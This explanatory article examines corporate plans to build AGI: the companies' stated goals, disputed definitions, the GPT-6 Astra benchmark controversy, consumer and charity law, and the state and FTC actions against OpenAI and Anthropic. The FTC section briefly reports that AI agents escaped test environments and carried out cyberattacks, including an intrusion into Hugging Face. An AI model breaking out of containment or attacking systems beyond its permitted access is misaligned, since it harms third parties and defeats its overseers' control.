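# Should a company's stated plan to build artificial general intelligence change how the public and regulators respond?

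## Which companies say they are building AGI, and what do they mean by it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of it. Both terms are loose, and companies define them differently. Several of the largest technology companies, and at least one start-up with no other business, have publicly said they intend to build one or the other. Such a statement (an AGI plan) is odd for a company to publish because it concerns a system that the company cannot yet sell and often cannot define, and that some of the same companies warn could be dangerous. Governments and the public have to decide whether the statement alone is a reason to act.

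On 18 January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said in a post that the company's vision was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly, and make it widely available", as KTVU quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg plans to build advanced AI, worrying experts* (2024). To open-source a model is to publish it so that anyone can download, run and alter it. In the accompanying video, which VentureBeat quoted, he gave a commercial reason: the assistants and business tools that Meta wanted to offer next would need advances in reasoning, planning, memory and other abilities. He said that by the end of the year Meta would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard processor for training large models. Silicon UK's *Meta Criticised Over ‘Irresponsible’ AI Plans* noted that outside researchers had put Meta's 2023 orders at 150,000. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the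 price Futurism gave, 350,000 chips would cost a little over $10 billion.

*Meta's "general intelligence" quest* (Axios, 2024) reports that when The Verge, a technology magazine, pressed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for a definition of AGI, he said that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" and that what mattered to him was breadth. Axios added that none of the companies then pursuing AGI could clearly say what it was or how they would know they had it.

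Reactions to Meta's plan were split. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton and a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, told the Guardian that it was "so irresponsible for a company to suggest it". According to a fuller quotation in Futurism, she objected to the open release of AGI before anyone had worked out how to regulate it, though she thought AGI was many years away. David Thiel, then chief scientist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Rolling Stone that the "general intelligence" part was "just as vaporous as the 'metaverse'", the virtual world after which Facebook had renamed itself. At about the same time, Meta's own chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told an audience in Davos that the field was nowhere near human-level intelligence and that he would be happy to end his career with something as smart as a cat.

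Neither Hall nor Thiel expected AGI soon, but they disagreed about how seriously to take the post. Hall thought it showed what a rich company would try to do, and that this was reason enough for regulators to start work with some urgency. If she was right, waiting for the finished system would waste the warning. Thiel thought the post was talk, of a kind the company had produced before, in which case a regulator who responds to an AGI plan is responding to marketing. Meta's chip purchases are some evidence against Thiel's view, though the company had other uses for the chips.

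Politicians had already reacted to Meta's AI by then, but to an existing model. Nover recalls in *Why Meta opened up* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta in 2023 to demand answers about the release of its language model LLaMA.

### The announced plans

Declaring an intention to build AGI was already fairly common before 2020. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, counted 45 AGI projects in 30 countries in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the count in 2020 and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Few of these were large, and many were at universities. For most projects, the stated intention was not much of a guide to whether anything would come of it. The plans in the table differ mainly because most of the companies behind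 them can pay for the attempt.

| Developer | Date | Stated goal | Term used | Target or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) | From 2010 | Build general AI systems | "AGI" | Around 2030, possibly 2029 (forecast of May 2026) |
| OpenAI | April 2018 | Attempt to build safe AGI directly | "AGI" | None |
| xAI | July 2023 | Build an AGI that seeks to understand the universe | "AGI" | No fixed date; Elon Musk's forecasts have moved |
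| Meta | January 2024 | Build general intelligence and open-source it | "general intelligence" | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Build a single product | "safe superintelligence" | None |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Help the world through the arrival of very capable AI | "powerful AI" | As early as 2026 (forecast) |
| Meta | July 2025 | Build AI that serves each person's own goals | "personal superintelligence" | None |
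| Alibaba | September 2025 | Go past AGI to a system beyond human ability | "artificial superintelligence" | None |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | Build very capable AI that stays within human control | "humanist superintelligence" | None |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | Give everyone an AGI; build an automated AI researcher | "personal AGI" | March 2028, for "a significant fraction" of its research |

OpenAI's two entries show that a company's plan can change considerably while it keeps using the term AGI. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI said it would "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), written by the company's chief executive, focused on distribution, with the goal of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible.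 heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) treats that document as a turn away from AGI and towards questions of power. Six weeks later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed a personal AGI for everyone on Earth as one of OpenAI's three current goals, alongside faster economic growth and the automated researcher.

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describe an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. In October 2025, Altman had named the same month as a goal and said OpenAI might fail to reach it.

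Most of the other dates in the table are even less firm, because they are executives' forecasts about the field rather than commitments. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, told Axios in May 2026 that he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as possible (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He said in the same interview that he deliberately chose "a little bit provocative" terms to get governments and economists to prepare. Later that year, in a message to staff about his move from running the laboratory to chairing it, he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Google DeepMind is much more reserved when it describes itself, mentioning AGI as something that comes "ultimately" and giving no year.

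Some companies that say they are building AGI have little else to announce. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they said at the start that the firm would have one goal and one product. Musk founded xAI to build AGI, and has said that Tesla, his car company, might also reach it through its humanoid robot. Alibaba, by contrast, already has a very large retail and cloud-computing business. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal at its annual cloud conference.

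Anthropic avoids the term "AGI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he found it imprecise and loaded with science fiction. He instead used "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. That description meets most definitions of AGI and some of superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, contrasted "humanist" superintelligence with systems that have unlimited autonomy, implying that Microsoft will not build such systems.

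Meta switched its term from AGI to "superintelligence." In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote of "personal superintelligence" and, as Fortune (2025) reported, said that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. A critic in Tech Policy Press called the new term a rebrand of AGI, which had grown stale. By August 2026, Meta's stated aim was to spread the benefits of superintelligence widely, as set out in a 6,500-word manifesto that Axios covered in *Zuckerberg* (2026). The software writer Jeremy Daly counted more than fifty uses of the word in the manifesto and found no definition (*The Future is for Everyone Meta*).

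A rule that applied to companies using the term "AGI" would therefore have covered OpenAI throughout and missed Anthropic. Whether it covered Meta would have depended on whether "general intelligence" counts. Anyone responding to these plans has to look at what each company says it plans to build.

### What the words mean

OpenAI's definition is the best known. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must therefore do the work without a person directing each step, and do it better than people across more than half of the economy's valuable work. Whether a system qualifies could depend on whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages, and on whether physical labour counts, since a language model cannot do it. Work also tends to lose economic value once machines do it cheaply, so the range of work the definition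 covers may shrink as AI systems improve. OpenAI and Microsoft later wrote a separate definition into their contract, and a great deal of money depended on it.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes replacing a single threshold for AGI with ratings of a system's performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). A general system reaches its level over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is the top level of general performance. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy, which is part of OpenAI's definition, on a separate scale because they regard it as a choice about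 how people use a system as much as a property of the system. By their ratings, ChatGPT was already "emerging AGI" in 2023.

Other researchers define AGI by a test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, so a high score on familiar tasks proves little. He designed puzzles to measure this efficiency. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the standard psychological model of human abilities to compare AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored a little under 60 per cent overall and zero for storing long-term memories. A test-based definition makes it possible to show that a claim to have built AGI is false, but companies can tailor their systems to the test.

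Superintelligence is even less well defined. Fortune (2025) reports that no formal definition is generally agreed on, but that people typically use the term for an intelligence far beyond human ability in almost every domain, including social skill and scientific creativity. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says AGI itself is too loosely defined to evaluate scientifically. When Fortune (2025) raised such doubts with Google about a paper on AGI safety, a spokesperson replied that the paper's approach could apply to more than one definition. That is reasonable for safety research, where the precautions may be much the same under different definitions. It works less well for a plan to build AGI, because outsiders can't judge how close a company is to succeeding without knowing what would count as success.

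### GPT-6 Astra: one model, several answers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, greeted reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The launch materials, however, contain no formal claim of AGI (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

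Astra comes closer than its predecessor to the Charter's definition of AGI but hardly meets it. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating workflows with many steps. These scores support the claim of greater autonomy but are hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most valuable work. Without human scores for comparison, they don't settle the question.

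On DeepMind's scale, ChatGPT was already "emerging AGI" in 2023, about three years before Brockman's announcement, so Astra surely qualifies too. The remaining dispute would be over whether Astra matches the median skilled adult across most cognitive tasks, and settling that would take a wide range of tests.

OpenAI relied on ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve essentially all of them. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the result depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, the foundation found that Astra scored 62.7 per cent. It obtained the 99.9 per cent score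 with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

The higher number is legitimate, since people also remember what they were just thinking, but it measures something different from Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. Early coverage compared the two, a mismatch that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected in its own reporting. The fair comparison, 62.7 against 7.8 per cent, still shows a very large increase.

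ARC Prize itself declined to call the model AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking. Its organisers point out that the puzzles, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the test covers one part of intelligence and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared that AGI had arrived but did not define it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that doing so muddies the debate and that Astra falls short of conventional definitions anyway. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports both men's statements.

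So Brockman could say that AGI had arrived, his company could decline to claim it, and the makers of the test could deny it, without any of them getting a fact wrong. A legal duty that began "when a company builds AGI" would have been useless that week unless the law specified whose definition applied.

### Who can respond

Several kinds of authority could act on an AGI plan, and each would look at something different. Securities regulators, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, look at what a company tells investors. Consumer-protection agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, look at what it tells customers. Competition authorities look at its mergers, partnerships and control of chips or data. US state attorneys general enforce consumer law and supervise charities, so those of Delaware and California have a say over OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. Newer AI-specific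 bodies, including the European Commission's AI Office, mostly work from a model's properties, such as the computing power used to train it. Members of the public can refuse a product, oppose a data centre or vote. Legislatures have the most options, and could impose a duty on companies that announce AGI plans, provided they could define which announcements count.

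## How does a plan to build AGI differ from a claim about a product?

Most announcements mix several kinds of statement, which makes it hard to define which announcements count. In one launch post, a company can report a test score, forecast the next few years, say what it means to build, promise caution and express a hope for humanity. These statements differ in what would make them false and in how soon anyone could find out. A claim about a product on sale is the easiest to police, because people can test the product. A plan to build AGI is a statement of intention, so it is false only if the company doesn't intend to build AGI.

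### Five kinds of statement

The examples in the table are simplified versions of sentences that AI companies use.

| Kind | Example | What makes it false, or breaks it | When people can know | Who is wronged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product claim | "Our model scores X" | The product doesn't do it | At once, by testing | Buyers, and competitors who told the truth |
| Prediction | "We expect AGI by 2028" | The date passes without AGI, or the speaker never expected it | On the date, or earlier if internal records show disbelief | People who planned around it, if the speaker had no belief or no grounds |
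| Statement of intention | "We intend to build AGI" | The speaker doesn't mean to | Whenever evidence of the real purpose comes out | People who acted on it, such as investors and recruits |
| Commitment | "We will stop if it is unsafe" | The speaker carries on when the condition arises | When the condition arises, if outsiders can see it | Whoever received the commitment |
| Value statement | "AGI should benefit all of humanity" | No fact about the world, though the speaker may not hold the value | Perhaps never | Usually no one, unless it passed for an assurance |

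The philosophy of language helps distinguish intentions from commitments. J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that some sentences perform an act instead of describing something. A person who says "I promise" has promised, even if she secretly plans to do nothing. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), John Searle sorted such acts partly by whether the words must match the world, as in an assertion, or the speaker must later make the world match the words, as in a commitment.

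Austin listed "intend" and "plan" among the verbs that commit the speaker. Searle kept the category but excluded "intend", and his view fits ordinary practice better. Someone who says she intends to move to Spain can change her mind without wronging anyone, unless she knew that others were relying on her. By the same reasoning, a company that sincerely announces an AGI plan and later drops it has broken no commitment.

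Searle argued in *Speech Acts* (1969) that a promise has to offer something the hearer wants, and that a pledge to do what the hearer dreads is closer to a threat. An investor may therefore correctly understand "we will build AGI" as a near-promise, while someone who fears AGI correctly understands it as a warning.

### Testing the distinction on real sentences

OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data-science tasks, a line that the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes. Anyone with the tasks and some human results can check this product claim. A true score can still mislead if the company leaves out the conditions, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The *Complaint* also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The phrase is partly figurative, but "Ph.D.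 level" sounds like a test result, and a buyer could reasonably take it as one.

The closest actual statement to "we expect AGI by 2028" is OpenAI's about automating much of its research by March 2028. In 2025 OpenAI called this a goal, which is a statement of intention. In 2026 it called it an "internal belief", which is a prediction, and one so hedged that missing the date would hardly make it false. Companies' forecasts about their own work tend to shift in this way because a company, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence whether its forecast comes true.

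"We intend to build AGI" is easier to classify. OpenAI's Charter uses the word "attempt", so the statement would be false if nobody at the company were trying, but not if they tried and failed. It is hard to believe that the largest developers aren't trying, given how much they spend on chips. A small start-up, though, could put AGI on its website to attract money or staff and then work on something else.

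A statement like "we will stop if it is unsafe" is difficult to classify. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. This is worded as a preference, but the next sentence calls it "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", which could mean that OpenAI has just made the commitment or that it would if the others did. The essay doesn't say who would decide whether a particular way of building superintelligence gave up control. It does propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But in a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called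 the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Until those details exist, OpenAI's sentence is a statement of values presented as a commitment.

Anthropic made a statement on the same day that was easier to check. Amodei said the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, gives the dates of the delay as November to January. He adds that from then on Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Because the waiting period is a specific number of days, Anthropic's staff, or outside evaluators with access, could tell whether the company kept to it, though most other people would have to take its word.

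Altman's statement of principles from April 2026 makes a commitment about transparency and a forecast about safety that could be mistaken for a commitment. He wrote that OpenAI "will be transparent about when, how, and why" its operating principles change, so an unexplained change would break that commitment. On safety, he expected "there will be periods" when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. If no such period came, he would have been wrong but would not have broken a promise. In TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’*, Graham Barlow complained that the document's softer language gave OpenAI more room for manoeuvre than it had before.

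OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity". Saying that AGI should benefit all of humanity would clearly be a value statement, but to ensure something is to take responsibility for it, so the mission states an aim and could be read as a commitment to everyone alive. Because it sets no amount of benefit and no date, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it. How to classify the sentence probably depends on where it appears. It is a value statement on a careers page, but beside assurances to parents it may work as a claim that the product is safe.

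### How consumer law treats them

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, said in a 1983 policy statement that a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

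Objective claims also need substantiation, which means the company must have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. The amount of evidence required depends on the claim, the harm that would follow if it were false, and the cost of testing it. A company that says "tests show" must have the tests.

Puffery, such as "the smartest AI in the world", needs no proof because courts assume that no reasonable buyer relies on it. But context can make puffery misleading. Pizza Hut sued its rival Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a US appeals court found that the slogan was puffery by itself but became misleading when Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the slogan affected what people bought.

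Statements about the future can be deceptive too. In 1885, an English court held in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* that company directors had committed fraud by saying they were borrowing money to expand when they meant to pay off debts. The court reasoned that their intention was a fact, and that they had lied about it. US law also treats a promise as fraud if the speaker never intended to keep it, and a forecast can mislead if the speaker had no reasonable basis for it. The FTC has often treated broken promises about data as deception. In 2011, it charged Facebook with telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public, and Facebook settled.

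Facebook's promise concerned the service its users were already using. An AGI plan is harder to treat as material, because a subscriber who wants help with spreadsheets probably doesn't care whether the supplier also intends to build AGI. Investors may care a great deal, but securities law has its own rules on forward-looking statements. Members of the public who worry about the plan have usually bought nothing because of it, so consumer law gives them little protection.

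Under section 4 of the Australian Consumer Law, a business's representation about a "future matter" is misleading if the business had no reasonable grounds for making it. The business must produce some evidence of its grounds, or the court assumes it had none. The rule covers statements about what the business itself will or won't do, and it isn't limited to dealings with consumers. A company that told Australian customers or partners to expect AGI by 2028 might therefore have to show its grounds for the forecast. In the United States, the FTC would normally have to prove that the company lacked a basis for it.

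It therefore matters whether a statement is about the future. In 2020 Australia's competition regulator lost an appeal against the supermarket chain Woolworths, which had labelled its disposable picnic plates "biodegradable and compostable". The regulator argued that the label predicted what would happen to the plates after people threw them away, so Woolworths had to show its grounds for the prediction. The court held that the label described a present property of the plates. The statement "Our model is on the path to AGI" would raise the same problem, because it describes the model's present state by reference to AGI, which may never exist.

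### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla sold a plan and a product under one name. From 2016 it sold an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability", most of which was to arrive later as software. Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but neither happened.

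Courts have mostly treated Tesla's self-driving timelines as plans. In September 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed a shareholder suit over the company's self-driving statements. Tesla had argued that some of the statements were puffery and others were protected forward-looking statements. She agreed that its statements about future plans could not support a claim. In a separate suit by buyers, Tesla's lawyers argued that failing to reach "a long-term, aspirational goal" is not fraud.

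The buyers had more success, for a while, with Tesla's statement that its cars had all the hardware they would need for full self-driving. The statement describes present equipment, although its truth depends on software that doesn't exist yet. In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the buyers go ahead with claims based on it and on the promised coast-to-coast drive, so at least one timeline could also support a legal claim. She certified classes of California buyers in August 2025. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that an appeals court threw out her order on 16 October 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court did so because the buyers hadn't proved they had all seen the same statement about hardware on Tesla's website, a reason that didn't depend on whether the statement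 was true.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, challenged the names of Tesla's products. According to the department's account in SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*, Tesla's marketing used the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021 and said that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla could have defended "designed to" as a description of its engineers' aims, but the DMV read it as a claim about the cars on sale, which could not drive themselves at the time or when the case ended.

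The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. On 16 December 2025 the department adopted the judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

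Accounts differ on whether the finding also covered the name "Full Self-Driving". Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* reports that it did. The DMV mentions only "Autopilot" in its account of the finding and says Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla sued on 13 February 2026 to overturn the decision, which it called "wrongful and baseless", according to Tech Times' *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026). Tesla says it tells customers several times during the purchase that the cars are not fully autonomous.

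The case about names led Tesla to change its marketing, while its forecasts did it little harm in court. This is partly because a licensing authority doesn't have to find thousands of buyers who read the same web page. The DMV could also measure the cars against a standard, since California law defines an autonomous vehicle and engineers grade driving automation on an agreed six-level scale. AGI has no such standard. If OpenAI sold a subscription called "Personal AGI", a regulator could treat the name as a product claim, like "Autopilot". OpenAI could reply that the term is too vague for anyone to rely on, and quote its own chief executive in support.

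### State lawsuits that use the mission as evidence

Florida has tried to treat OpenAI's mission as a safety claim. Its attorney general sued the company and Altman on 1 June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. In one section of the complaint, the attorney general argues that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as trustworthy and safe. He first quotes the mission sentence and OpenAI's remark that safety is "core to our mission", then cites the company's assurances to parents and its advertisements about running a farm or a family business.

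Taken alone, the mission sentence is weak evidence, because it concerns a future system and sounds like optimism that courts call puffery. Florida's argument depends on reading it alongside other statements, much as Pizza Hut's did. A judge would probably give more weight to the specific assurances to parents and to the complaint that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The complaints describe a façade of safety that includes OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status and an unfulfilled pledge to direct more of its computing power to safety research. The pledge is more useful to the states than the nonprofit status because it was a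 commitment about resources, which makes it possible to measure whether OpenAI kept it. The states are using the pledge to show that consumers got a false impression, which is easier than claiming a right to the computing power.

Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A court that granted this demand would be using a law about misleading customers to regulate the plan itself, not just OpenAI's advertising. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced protections for different age groups, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

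### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking at allegations of unfair or deceptive acts (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Deception requires a misleading statement or omission, but a practice can be unfair without any statement if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

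So the FTC can examine both what the companies said and what they did, and its requests suggest that it is doing so. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. It requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, which concern conduct, and marketing materials and privacy policies, which concern statements. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, by Maria Curi of Axios (2026), attributes that description to one unnamed person. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency issued the subpoenas over possible consumer-protection violations.

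The companies' conduct seems to have prompted the inquiry. Both had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, including a July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. State attorneys general (2026) had already written to OpenAI on 4 August, saying that the intrusion might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws and asking it to preserve its records. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Reuters in September that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that he also said the logs showed the systems following instructions and not acting on their own.

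Neither the FTC nor the press has described any question to the companies about their plans to build AGI. The marketing documents could make those plans relevant if, for example, a company had used its mission to reassure customers, as Florida alleges OpenAI did. On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) cites an FTC spokesperson as saying that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Infobae reports that by 4 November the agency had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony.

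## What does an AGI plan legally bind a company to?

Taken alone, an AGI plan in a blog post or a keynote does not legally bind a company to anything. Under contract law, courts mostly enforce promises when someone gave something in return or lost something by reasonably relying on them. Public announcements occasionally qualify. In 1892 an English court made the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company pay £100 to a woman who caught influenza after using its product, because its advertisement had offered that sum to anyone who did. That advertisement included a specific act and a reward. The plan that Altman and Pachocki published in June 2026 contains the sentence "Our first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", which does not specify anything for the reader to do or any way to measure service.

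A stated mission can still become legally binding if the company writes it into a legally enforceable document, such as a charity's founding papers, a corporate charter or a contract. OpenAI has done all three, so most of the evidence comes from one company.

### Charitable purpose

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. Its certificate of incorporation names a purpose, and its directors must use its assets for that purpose. OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015 and ran it from California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it.

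A company's stated purpose can change. OpenAI's founding purpose, as quoted in a January 2026 federal court order in *Musk v. Altman*, was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and did not mention AGI. By 2025 the mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also repeatedly reworded the mission in its tax filings. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, notes that the word "safely" was eventually dropped, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, shows that the 2024 version cut several sentences down to one. Tax authorities may consider those filings when deciding whether a charity qualifies for its exemption, but rewording the mission in a tax filing doesn't amend the certificate of incorporation.

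In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". An official elected by a state of about a million people therefore legally represents everyone AGI might affect. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used OpenAI's mission as a legal instrument to press the company to change its proposal. In 2025, without a trial, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation.

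Both states attached conditions before they agreed, in October 2025, not to object:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the new corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
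- The committee's chair, at first the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the corporation's board meetings but not sit on its board.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds oversight requirements. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's mission or control, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum lists no penalties, and the notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected to a change would have three weeks to negotiate or to sue under the ordinary law of charities.

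How much this constrains OpenAI depends largely on the nonprofit's directors. Delaware required only two of them to be off the corporation's board within a year, so the rest may sit on both boards and supervise themselves. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned within days and most of the directors who had voted against him left, which tends to support Weissman's conclusion.

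The conditions also concern releases more than research. They don't cover whether OpenAI may build AGI, or what it must show before trying. The committee oversees "model development and deployment" and may require mitigation measures, which could presumably include a pause in training. But the only measure that either state names is halting a release. That power would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they did it from a test environment.

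### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce the nonprofit's purpose himself. He had helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for its office rent. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust. Property in such a trust must be used for a stated charitable purpose, and Musk argued that the defendants had broken the trust by turning OpenAI into a closed, profit-making business.

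Musk first had to show that he was entitled to sue. California once let only its attorney general sue to enforce charitable trusts. In 1964 the state's supreme court extended that right to people with a "special interest" in a trust, and later cases extended it to donors. In her order in *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk to sue on that basis. A member of the public who had given nothing and merely feared what OpenAI might build would not have been entitled to sue.

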